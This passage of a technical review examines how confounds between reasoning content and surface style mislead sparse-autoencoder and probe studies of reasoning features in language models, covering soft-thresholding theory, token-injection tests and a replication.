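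When turning thinking off removes more style than content, ranking features by difference will put style features above equally strong content features. Suppose, for illustration, that no-thinking answers contain 80% of the reasoning in the full traces but only 30% of the markers. A pure content feature with $\alpha = 4$ then shows a difference of $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, while a pure style feature with $\beta = 4$ shows $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$.

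### Why statistical adjustment cannot replace the missing cells

Researchers often try to correct for an unwanted difference by measuring it and subtracting its effect. This works only if that difference and the property of interest sometimes vary separately in the data.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, which they took to represent three types of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (choosing the best explanation). A probe that read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, identified the type with 100% accuracy. Because each type came from a single dataset, the probe could have succeeded by recognising the dataset.

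Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to predict the hidden states from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted its predictions from the hidden states. The probe's accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, which is chance level for three types. They conclude that format explained the entire separation.

The first result shows that perfect accuracy is no evidence of a representation of reasoning type, but the second doesn't show that the model lacks one. A regression on dataset identity in effect subtracts each dataset's average hidden state. Since each dataset contained only one type of reasoning, this also subtracted the average of each type, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. To separate type from dataset, the researchers would have needed several types within one dataset, or one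 type in several formats.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled all four cells for a different property, whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. Test prompts usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and ordinary requests are usually casual. Devbunova added casual test prompts from a dialogue dataset and had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in test formats. One probe learned from the two usual cells and another from all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

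| Cells used in training | Test, rigid format | Test, casual format | Ordinary use, rigid format | Ordinary use, casual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two usual cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The two probes are almost indistinguishable on the two usual cells, but the other cells show that the first probe was detecting format. With $C$ as a test and $S$ as a rigid format, the first probe has an $\alpha$ of 0, a $\beta$ of 94.5 percentage points and a $\gamma$ of 4.3. The second probe used activations from the same model and had an $\alpha$ of 100 points, so the first probe's failure does not show that the model lacked information about a prompt's purpose. A probe trained on a contrast that confounds content with style can therefore miss a content signal that a better training set would reveal.

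All the ordinary requests came from one collection of user conversations and all the test prompts came from other datasets, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the collection. A filled grid doesn't rule this out, because it controls only the two properties on its axes.

### A contrast that succeeded too early

Researchers can detect some confounds without building new cells. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) found one by checking how early in the network their contrast worked. They wanted a direction in a distilled DeepSeek model that would mark when the model had settled on an answer, so they could make it stop sooner.

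They measured how well a direction separated two groups by its AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their first contrast, between the answer tokens of correct and incorrect attempts, reached 0.955, which would normally be an excellent result.

But it reached 0.955 at the embedding layer. This layer looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, before the model has combined information from different tokens or computed anything, so a direction that separates the groups there must be based on the tokens themselves. The value stayed near 0.95 through all 28 layers, so later computation added nothing to the separation. Jayabahu and Adeleke rejected the contrast as a surface confound.

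The contrast they kept compares positions within the same correct attempt, before and after the point where the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer reaches 0.9 and stays at or above that level. The problem, its difficulty and the length of the trace are therefore the same on both sides. This contrast had an AUROC of 0.573 at the embedding layer and 0.758 at layer 18, which they went on to use. If they had judged by AUROC alone, they would have chosen the wrong direction.

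The embedding check can expose a confound but cannot rule one out. It would catch a detector of the single word "wait", which would succeed at the embedding layer, but miss a detector of the phrase "let me check". The model has to combine those three words first, so the detector's AUROC would rise over the early layers much as a content feature's might. The contrast the researchers kept also compares late positions with early ones, as they acknowledge. Late passages contain more concluding phrases, and the direction may partly track those. The researchers therefore base their argument on whether the direction affects when the model stops, not on its AUROC.

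Contrasts between traces and web text would almost certainly fail the check, because the two collections have such different vocabularies. Some of the selected features might still respond to something other than vocabulary, but the separation would not be evidence that they do.

### A steering vector that captured an answer label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a different confound by testing the result of a contrast on new problems. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" conflicts with "Alice is married to Bob". The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right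 on nearly all the entailment problems and wrong on every contradiction.

A common way to repair such a failure is to average the model's activations over its successes and over its failures, then use the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Adding this vector while the model answers is supposed to strengthen whatever produced the successes. In this case, almost all the successes were entailment problems and almost all the failures were contradictions, so the vector could represent a preference for one label over the other and have nothing to do with logic.

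On the contradiction problems, the vector looked like a complete repair, raising accuracy from zero to 100%. But a model that answered "contradiction" to everything would also score 100% on those problems. Yuan and Vlachos therefore devised a cross-rule transfer test, which has four steps:

1. Find types of problem that the model already solves at least 95% of the time.
2. Add the steering vector on all of those problems.
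3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many wrong answers use the label that the vector was meant to promote.
4. If accuracy stays above 95%, classify the vector as a repair of the reasoning. If it collapses and the errors mostly use the promoted label, classify it as a label bias.

On 500 entailment problems, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. Yuan and Vlachos reproduced the full apparent repair on the contradiction problems by adding the vector only at the final label. Adding it only during the preceding chain of thought repaired nothing. Both results suggest that the vector biases the final answer toward "contradiction".

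The diagnosis is best supported at the chosen steering strength of 1.5. The paper reports that no weaker setting restores correct answers on contradiction problems without harming those on entailment problems, but its results for strengths from 0.25 to 1 show perfect accuracy on the original benchmark, which includes both kinds of problem. The paper does not resolve this conflict. Like the embedding check, the fourth step is better at refuting a claim than at confirming one, because a vector with a weak label bias could still pass. Such a bias might change only the answers in which the model had little confidence and leave the others intact.

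The test can distinguish promoting the label from repairing the logic, which the original contrast could not. Both produce the right answer on the contradiction problems, but promoting the label produces the wrong one on the entailment problems.

### What a contrast does establish

A large contrast shows that a feature carries information about which of two collections a passage came from. That is enough for some practical purposes, such as sorting new passages from the same two collections. Large contrasts can also identify candidate features to test, which is how Ma and colleagues use them.

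A contrast can also rule out candidates. If a feature shows no difference between traces and web text, $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ is close to zero and the feature can't be a pure content feature. This inference holds only if the comparison text lacks reasoning, so it fails for comparisons with no-thinking answers or with words elsewhere in the same trace, where a content feature should be active on both sides.

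To call a candidate a reasoning feature, researchers need evidence from the other two cells. Paraphrases can supply reasoning without the usual markers. For markers without reasoning, researchers can insert the words into ordinary text or, as in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), ask a model to write "First" and "Next" without calculating anything. To test a probe on existing traces, they can look for passages where the usual link between markers and reasoning is absent. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) selects passages whose vocabulary suggests a different operation from the one they perform.

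It is hard to write text that fits either cell exactly. The terse ticket solution has a notational style of its own, and a feature that does not activate on it might still track reasoning, but only in prose. Testing several rewrites of the same reasoning helps with both problems. Text with only markers has the opposite problem, because some markers create content. Adding "therefore" between "The shop was closed" and "I went home" creates an inference, so a feature that responds to the passage may be responding to more than the word.

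## A mathematical argument that sparse dictionaries favour recurring cues

Comparing reasoning traces with web text does not show whether a selected feature tracks content or style. Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect style. They argue that a sparse autoencoder can easily keep a pattern that always points in the same direction, but loses most of a pattern that is spread over many directions. Suppose the word "wait" produces the first kind of pattern and correcting an error produces the second. The feature strengths will then mostly reflect the word, even if the model represents both equally strongly.

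### A cue in one direction and content in many

Ma and colleagues model the activation at a token as a sum of two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is the cue, which has the same direction $v_1$ and strength $a$ every time. The second part, $b\,g$, stands for whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. Each coordinate of $g$ comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance $1/(k-1)$, so the squared length of $g$ averages 1 for any $k$.

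We call the squared length of each part its energy. With $a = b = 1$, the cue and the spread part have equal energy on average. The cue's energy is all in one coordinate of size 1, while the spread part's energy is divided among $k-1$ coordinates. If $k-1 = 100$, those coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$.

In the ticket problem, one correction might concern a child fare and the next a wrong sign in an equation. Under the model's assumptions, these two corrections push the activation in unrelated directions, while "wait" pushes it in the same direction both times.

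The dictionary in this model contains exactly the $k$ directions that make up the activation, so the autoencoder doesn't need to learn them. The only unknown is how much strength each direction keeps under the sparsity rule.

### How the penalty shrinks each coordinate

Because the directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction error is a sum of separate errors, one for each coordinate. The L1 penalty is also a sum over coordinates, so each one can be solved alone. Let $x$ be the true size of a coordinate and $z$ the strength that the code gives it. The cost is

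$$(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z|$$

For positive $x$ and $z \ge 0$, the cost expands to $z^2 - (2x-\lambda)z + x^2$, a parabola with its lowest point at $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, that value of $z$ is the best strength. If $x$ is smaller, the lowest point lies below zero, so the cost rises from $z = 0$ onwards and the best strength is 0. The same holds for negative coordinates with the signs reversed.

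Every coordinate therefore moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes exactly zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 1$, it changed strengths of 5, 3 and 0.4 to 4.5, 2.5 and 0.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the shrinkage to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties. It also appears in trained autoencoders. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers. When Bal kept the same features active and refitted only their strengths, the strengths rose by 22.5% in the autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty and hardly changed (−0.05%) in one trained with a Top-K rule.

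Refitting of this kind corrects the strengths of the remaining coordinates, but it can't restore those that the penalty has set to zero. Ma and colleagues' argument depends mainly on the zeroed coordinates.

### How much of each part survives

Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so the threshold $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of its energy for any $k$.

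The fate of the spread part depends on how the threshold compares with the typical size of a coordinate, $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. Their ratio is

$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Ma and colleagues' main theorem states that the average energy surviving in the spread part is at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad \varphi(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2}$$

where $\varphi(u)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $u$. The table works this out for three values of $k-1$. It also gives the exact share, from a formula that they derive on the way to the simpler bound.

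| Spread directions, $k-1$ | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Spread part kept, upper bound | Spread part kept, exact | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% | 64% |

At 25 directions, a typical coordinate is as large as the threshold, and some of the larger ones survive. At 400 directions, a coordinate survives only if it is at least four times the typical size, which almost never happens. Since $u^2$ grows in proportion to $k-1$, the surviving share falls exponentially with the number of directions.

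The same asymmetry appears when the code copies both parts exactly. The cue needs a total strength of 1, and the spread part needs about $0.8\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 4, 8 and 16 for the three rows of the table. With 400 directions, copying the spread part would add a penalty of $0.4 \times 16 = 6.4$ to avoid a reconstruction error of 1, so leaving it out gives a much lower total. The January 2026 preprint stated its main theorem in this form: a pattern spread over $k$ directions incurs about $\sqrt{k}$ times the penalty of an equally strong pattern in one direction.

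### Other sparsity rules

A Top-K rule does not shrink anything, but it still discards most of the spread part when K is small. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of energy it keeps is on average at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

With $K = 10$ and $k-1 = 1{,}000$, this is $0.01 \times 17.2$, or about 17%. Ten coordinates picked at random would hold only 1% of the energy. The logarithm accounts for the ten largest being well above average, but it overestimates their share, which is actually about 8%. The cue has size 1 among coordinates with a typical size of 0.03, so it is practically certain to be among the ten largest and keep all of its energy. To keep a fixed share of the spread part, K would have to grow almost in proportion to the number of directions.

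Most of the dictionaries that Ma and colleagues tested use a third rule. Twelve of their 14 main configurations use the two Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). These autoencoders leave a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. Their training penalises departures from a target number of active features, not the total strength. Among the main configurations, the L1 theorem strictly applies only to the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained for the distilled Llama model.

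Ma and colleagues do not analyse the threshold rule, but it can be applied to their model. With a threshold of 0.2, the cue keeps all of its energy, while the spread part keeps about 80% when spread over 25 directions, 26% over 100 and 0.1% over 400. The threshold rule therefore favours the cue, as the L1 penalty does, but the bias is much weaker unless the content is spread very widely.

### How this differs from feature absorption

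Researchers already knew that sparsity distorts a dictionary in another way, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their example is the word "short". A natural description of this word would use two features, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". The autoencoder can use only one feature by building the "starts with S" direction into its feature for "short" and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, the total activation strength falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

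Chanin and colleagues found this case in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most of the words they tried that began with S, but not on "short", which activated a feature for that particular word instead. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Absorption needs a hierarchy, in which one feature occurs only when a more general one does. In a toy experiment with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four as long as they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the second stopped responding when the first was present. Ma and colleagues' effect, which comes from soft-thresholding, needs no hierarchy and arises even with an ideal dictionary. It removes information from the code, whereas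 absorption moves it into another feature.

The two effects could occur together in a dictionary trained on reasoning traces. Suppose an autoencoder learned a general feature for corrections and a specific one for corrections that begin with "wait". Absorption could leave the general feature inactive whenever a correction began with "wait". The specific feature would then seem to detect only that wording, although it also encoded that a correction was under way.

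### Whether content is really spread out

The theorem is about concentrated and spread-out patterns, not words or reasoning. Ma and colleagues make that connection by letting $v_1$ stand for a cue and $g$ for the reasoning. If the labels were swapped, the same algebra would show that sparse dictionaries favour content. A sparse dictionary would also lose a conversational tone that the model represented in hundreds of varying directions.

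The argument therefore assumes that content has no stable direction of its own, which is part of what researchers dispute. This assumption affects the result even before any penalty applies. Because $g$ averages to zero, the average activation over many pieces of reasoning is $a\,v_1$. A researcher who subtracted the average activation on plain text from the average on traces would find only the cue, even without training an autoencoder.

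The details of a calculation plausibly vary in this way, since child fares and wrong signs have little in common. It is less obvious that the operation the model performs on them does too. Breaking a problem into parts, for example, might add a similar component to the activation whatever the problem is about, and *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* reports that one vector per operation can separate held-out passages.

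If operations do have shared directions, the asymmetry should weaken. Ma and colleagues did not test this inference from the model. Suppose half of the content's energy lies along one shared direction. That component has size 0.71, which the L1 penalty in the example reduces to 0.51, so the content keeps at least 26% of its energy however many other directions it uses. If only a tenth of the energy is shared, that minimum falls to 1.4%. The cue would still have an advantage in both cases, but the dictionary could contain a usable feature for the operation.

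The result also depends on the relative strength of the two parts. If $b$ is 5 instead of 1, with 100 directions and everything else unchanged, a typical coordinate has size 0.5 and $u$ is 0.4. The spread part then keeps about 50% of its energy, not far below the cue's 64%. (The simple bound is 184% here, so it is uninformative.) Ma and colleagues do not estimate $k$ or $b$ for a real model, so their theorem establishes a mechanism but not how large its effect is in practice.

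### A given dictionary and a learned one

Real dictionaries also differ from the one in the model. An autoencoder has to learn its directions, and it usually has far more of them than the activation has numbers, so they can't all be perpendicular.

Extra features could reduce the bias. If a mixture of 25 directions kept recurring, the autoencoder could give it its own feature. With equal coordinates of 0.2, the total strength needed would fall from 5 to 1. But this works only for mixtures that recur, and none do in this model because it draws a new mixture every time.

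Learning the dictionary can cause further problems. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate theoretical analysis, concludes that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features completely, except in extreme cases. An autoencoder can also learn a correct direction but fail to use it. Bal matched the known features of his toy network to the directions that a well-trained autoencoder had learned. For 2 of the 22 features with a close match, the matching unit was never active when the feature was present. Ma and colleagues' model rules out this failure because it always uses the best possible code for each activation, whereas a real encoder only approximates that code with a single calculation.

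Ma and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications. They call the analysis stylised, say it does not fully describe how autoencoders train, and use it to motivate experiments that insert cue words or paraphrase the reasoning.

The argument also suggests how a language model could represent content in full even if every feature in the dictionary failed those experiments. The sparsity rule would have left the content in the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, so researchers would have to look for it directly in the hidden states.

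## Tests that insert the cue words or rewrite the reasoning

If a candidate feature tracks a recurring cue, adding the cue to ordinary text should activate the feature, and rewriting reasoning without the cue should stop it from activating. Ma and colleagues tested both predictions. They inserted words into web text, then had a language model write counterexamples for the features that these insertions did not activate. Together, the tests cover two cases missing from the usual contrast set, ordinary text with the cue and reasoning without it.

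### Inserting the most activating tokens

Ma and colleagues call their first test token injection. For each candidate feature, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average strength on them, leaving out tokens that occurred fewer than five times. They also ranked bigrams and trigrams (runs of two or three tokens). The lists depend only on where the feature is strong, so they can contain any token, not just words like "wait".

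The researchers then compared 500 unmodified Pile passages of 64 tokens with 500 passages into which they had inserted some of the top-ranked tokens. They inserted the tokens in eight ways. Four used three single tokens, placed at the start of the passage, spread through it, substituted for random words, or written as a comma-separated list. With tokens placed at the start, "The museum opens at nine" might become "Wait perhaps need The museum opens at nine". Another method used two bigrams, and another used one trigram. The last two inserted tokens along with the words that often precede them, to preserve some local context.

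A passage's score was again the feature's highest strength at any token. The researchers calculated Cohen's d between modified and unmodified passages for each of the eight methods, and the largest value determined the feature's class. The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen modified passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unmodified one, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

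| Class | Cohen's d | Significance | Chance that the modified passage scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | below 56%, or not significant |

### How many candidates responded

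The next table gives the number of features in each class, in the same order, and then the combined share of the three token-driven classes. Each configuration has 100 candidates except Gemma 2 9B with s1K-1.1, which has 78. The first seven rows are the main experiments.

| Model and layer | s1K-1.1 | Token-driven to some degree | General Inquiry | Token-driven to some degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
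| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 54 / 10 / 15 / 21 | 79% | 47 / 11 / 25 / 17 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 / 6 / 16 / 55 | 45% | 33 / 8 / 15 / 44 | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 38 / 16 / 21 / 25 | 75% | 29 / 16 / 19 / 36 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 58 / 13 / 19 / 10 | 90% | 46 / 15 / 18 / 21 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 / 9 / 18 / 10 | 90% | 47 / 13 / 18 / 22 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 / 9 / 14 / 11 | 89% | 39 / 15 / 18 / 28 | 72% |
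| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 / 12 / 19 / 23 | 77% | 25 / 14 / 20 / 41 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 / 18 / 28 / 17 | 83% | 26 / 17 / 24 / 33 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 6 / 7 / 23 / 42 | 46% | 6 / 4 / 33 / 57 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 / 18 / 36 / 44 | 56% | 1 / 7 / 35 / 57 | 43% |

In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to some degree, with an average of 74%. For the distilled Llama model, the figures were 77% and 59%. The range of 45% to 90% holds only for the 14 main configurations, although Ma and colleagues' abstract gives it for all 22 they tested. The share fell to 43% for both Gemma 2 models with General Inquiry, and it rose to 95% and 96% when the researchers ranked the features of Gemma 3 4B by two other measures instead of Cohen's d.

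These totals depend heavily on the weak class. At d = 0.2, a modified passage outscores an unmodified one only 56% of the time, an effect much too small to show that the tokens explain the feature. Without the weak class, inserted tokens have a substantial effect on 29% to 75% of candidates in the main experiments, with an average of 56%, and on only 8% to 20% in the older Gemma 2 models.

Taking the strongest of eight results should add few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that does not respond to the tokens has less than a 1% probability of reaching d = 0.2 on any of the eight methods. The baseline is a more serious weakness, because the researchers compared modified passages with untouched ones, not with passages that contained three unrelated tokens. Where they reported results by method, placing tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of the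 features. A string of disconnected words at the start also disrupts the passage, and d includes any effect of that disruption.

The test also does not measure how much of a feature's usual response the injected tokens reproduce. Ma and colleagues examined this for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 with s1K-1.1, and report that injection raised activation to the level seen on real reasoning text. This is roughly true of the mean, which was 417 on unmodified passages, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, which closed about a third of the gap. A few very strong features can dominate the mean, because strengths vary enormously between features.

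A token-driven feature can track content rather than style. Suppose a feature responds to division, and its top tokens include "divided" and "÷". These are not hedges or planning phrases, but inserting them into a passage about a museum would probably activate the feature. It would then fail Ma and colleagues' second condition, because it responds to vocabulary even when the passage contains no reasoning. A researcher could still use it to learn something about the subject of a passage.

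### Counterexamples written by Gemini

In the main experiments, 364 of the 1,400 candidates were context-dependent, meaning that inserted tokens had little or no effect on them. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens, some reasoning passages that activate it strongly, and its strength at each token in them. It proposes a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
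2. It writes five passages that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also writes five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning, with the same meaning in different wording.
3. The researchers run these texts through the model under study. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if the feature's strength exceeds half its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the strength stays below one twentieth of that maximum.
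4. The search continues for up to ten rounds and stops early once it has three false positives and three false negatives.
5. Gemini reviews the evidence and classifies the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound.

The thresholds are demanding. If a feature's maximum is 100, a passage without reasoning must score above 50 to count, and a paraphrase must score below 5. Anything in between counts as neither.

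Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine and labeled 236 of them confounds with high confidence. Seven of the other 12 came from the distilled Llama model, so the verdicts were least certain for the only model in the study that had been trained to reason at length. The researchers also tested 126 features from the additional models and rankings, and none passed.

A persistent search can refute a detector that is usually right. If a feature wrongly responds to one in ten passages without reasoning, fifty attempts would produce at least three false positives about 89% of the time. But most searches were much shorter, because the counterexamples were easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features (they don't explain why the figure is not 248), and 115 of these needed at most two. Gemini had then written no more than ten texts of each kind, so at least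 three in ten had worked. Only three features used all ten rounds.

### One feature worked through

Whether these texts are good counterexamples depends on what they contain. Ma and colleagues published examples for all 20 features they analysed in one configuration, Gemma 3 4B at layer 22 with General Inquiry. Gemini concluded that feature 14872, a typical case, detects first-person planning, especially "I" combined with "need", "should" or "will", whether the subject is mathematics or a household task.

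The table compares three passages that activated the feature strongly with paraphrases that did not activate it.

| Problem | Original reasoning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Share 17 candies between 2 children | Divides to get 8.5, notices that half a candy is impossible, and turns to whole candies | Goes straight to whole-number division, with 8 each and 1 left over |
| Use up 4 erasers | Asks how many times 1 eraser can come out of 4, and recognises division | Divides the total by the number used per day |
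| Share 4 bananas between 2 friends | Recognises division and sets up 4 ÷ 2 | Recognises division and calculates 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |

The originals contain phrases such as "I should consider" and "I need to figure out", while the paraphrases are impersonal. The banana paraphrase is a convincing counterexample because it keeps both the choice of operation and the calculation. The candy paraphrase is weaker because Gemini removed some of the deliberation along with the first-person wording. In the original, the model rejects an unsuitable result and tries another approach, but the paraphrase leaves this out. A feature that tracked changes of approach should therefore also be inactive on the paraphrase.

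The false positives are less convincing. Gemini wrote them as text without reasoning, but all three describe a person working something out, and in the first two the person uses evidence to do it. In the first, someone assembling a bookshelf looks for pre-drilled holes near the edge to see which board goes at the bottom. In the second, someone checks the recommended tyre pressure on a car door and works out which tyre looks low. In the third, someone setting an alarm clock has to figure out which button changes the hour.

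The paraphrases show that feature 14872's response to a choice of operation depends on the wording, so it fails Ma and colleagues' third condition. The false positives do not establish that it responds to wording alone, because a feature that needed both a planning phrase and an actual plan would produce the same results. In the earlier notation, such a feature would have a large $\gamma$ and could have a $\beta$ of zero.

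Feature 4010, from the same configuration, has much clearer counterexamples. Gemini identified it as a detector of the phrase "First, I need to". The feature reached a strength of about 677 both on planning in reasoning traces and on passages that work nothing out, such as one about wiping crumbs off a table. It did not activate on a paraphrase that kept all the arithmetic, subtracting 1 lost stamp from 6 to get 5.

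Feature 491 has the opposite problem. In one original passage, the writer considers where ethical problems could arise in developing an AI system. Gemini's paraphrase asserts that the risks are greatest during data collection. Another paraphrase is a single sentence about why context helps an AI system understand its users. These paraphrases state conclusions, and a feature that tracked the process of reaching a conclusion should not activate on them.

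The quality of the counterexamples varies because the pipeline checked them only by measuring activation. Ma and colleagues describe no separate check, by people or another model, that the false positives contained no reasoning or that the paraphrases preserved it. Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the final verdict. Only these 20 of the 248 features in the main experiments have published examples that readers can judge.

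### The kinds of wording that activated the features

Gemini's interpretations of the 20 published features fall into three rough groups:

| What the feature appears to detect | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First-person planning phrases | 10 | "First, I need to", "I should", "My approach begins with" |
| Grammar and connectives of a procedure | 6 | "To [verb]…" for a purpose, "Then", "Next", "separately" |
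| Clusters of vocabulary | 4 | "break down" and "categorize"; "process" and "topic"; "cube" and "rectangle"; "eggs" and "sharing" |

Ma and colleagues also found features that responded to formal academic phrasing, such as "We are given", and to mathematical notation. The features in the vocabulary group are the least like the "wait" detector people usually imagine. One responded to nouns common in school word problems, including birds and eggs, and Gemini activated it with a passage about a garden full of wild birds.

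Planning phrases probably dominate this group partly because of the 64-token limit. A trace often opens by restating the question and announcing a plan, so candidate features that were active on these openings were more likely to be selected, and a feature for backtracking may never have been tested.

The list also shows that token injection can treat part of a longer phrase as context. Two of the 20 features appear to detect "First, I need to", yet the test classified both as context-dependent. That phrase is five tokens long, counting the comma, and the researchers inserted at most three tokens as a unit. For such features, the injection results therefore understate the role of style, even though the weak class overstates it for others.

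Properties other than wording can also be mistaken for reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the separation mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Inserting or rewriting individual phrases might not reveal this kind of difference.

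### Which features and models the result covers

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features selected by differences in activation, and acknowledge that some Pile passages may contain implicit reasoning. They present the result as guidance on what such selection can establish, and say it does not rule out that sparse autoencoders can represent some structure relevant to reasoning. A later survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), similarly treats the tests as a challenge to the label "abstract reasoning", and separately credits other studies with showing that such features can change a model's traces or strategies.

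The evidence on reasoning-trained models is thin. Only one of the six models, the distilled Llama model, was trained to reason, and only by imitation. Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples for 40 of its context-dependent features. As at the selection stage, the model was only reading text rather than solving a problem.

The result also may not apply to the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues labelled as uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Ma and colleagues used the same dictionary for the distilled model, but they chose candidates from it by Cohen's d, and Galichin and colleagues' ReasonScore may have picked out different features. ReasonScore depends on a word list, so there is reason to expect similar problems, but someone would have to run the tests on those 46 features to find out.

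### A replication with shuffled text

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) repeated the injection test on the distilled Llama model. With the s1K-1.1 dataset, the four classes contained 46, 12, 21 and 21 features, compared with the published 46, 12, 19 and 23. One figure from the selection stage did not match the original, but the classification was reproducible.

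They then asked whether the classes reflect a real difference in how the features work. For each feature, they measured how strongly a small change to each preceding token would alter the feature's strength. They converted the results into shares $p(t)$ that add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which they call feature nonlocality:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

The entropy is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. At layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68 bits, equivalent to roughly 21 and 26 equally influential tokens. When one feature of each type was paired at random, the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy in 73% of pairs at this layer and in up to 84% at other layers.

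A feature's token-injection class therefore predicts how much context it uses, although the difference between classes is modest. But a feature can use more context without tracking reasoning, since even a feature for the phrase "First, I need to" has to combine several tokens. Lin and colleagues also found a weak negative correlation (−0.21) between nonlocality and ReasonScore across 98 features, so features that scored well on the word list tended, if anything, to use slightly less context.

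Their paraphrase test has a baseline that Ma and colleagues' test lacks. A feature may weaken after a paraphrase because the words have changed, or because almost any disturbance would lower the activation of a passage chosen for being unusually high. Lin and colleagues therefore also shuffled the tokens of each passage, which keeps the words and destroys the meaning. They calculated how much of the original activation each version retained:

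$$R = \frac{z_{\text{version}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is its activation on an unrelated text. The feature's score is the median $R$ for paraphrases minus the median $R$ for shuffled text. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 4 on the paraphrase, 6 on the shuffled version and 0 on unrelated text. It retains 40% of its activation after paraphrasing and 60% after shuffling, so its score is −0.2, which means it depends more on the words than on the meaning.

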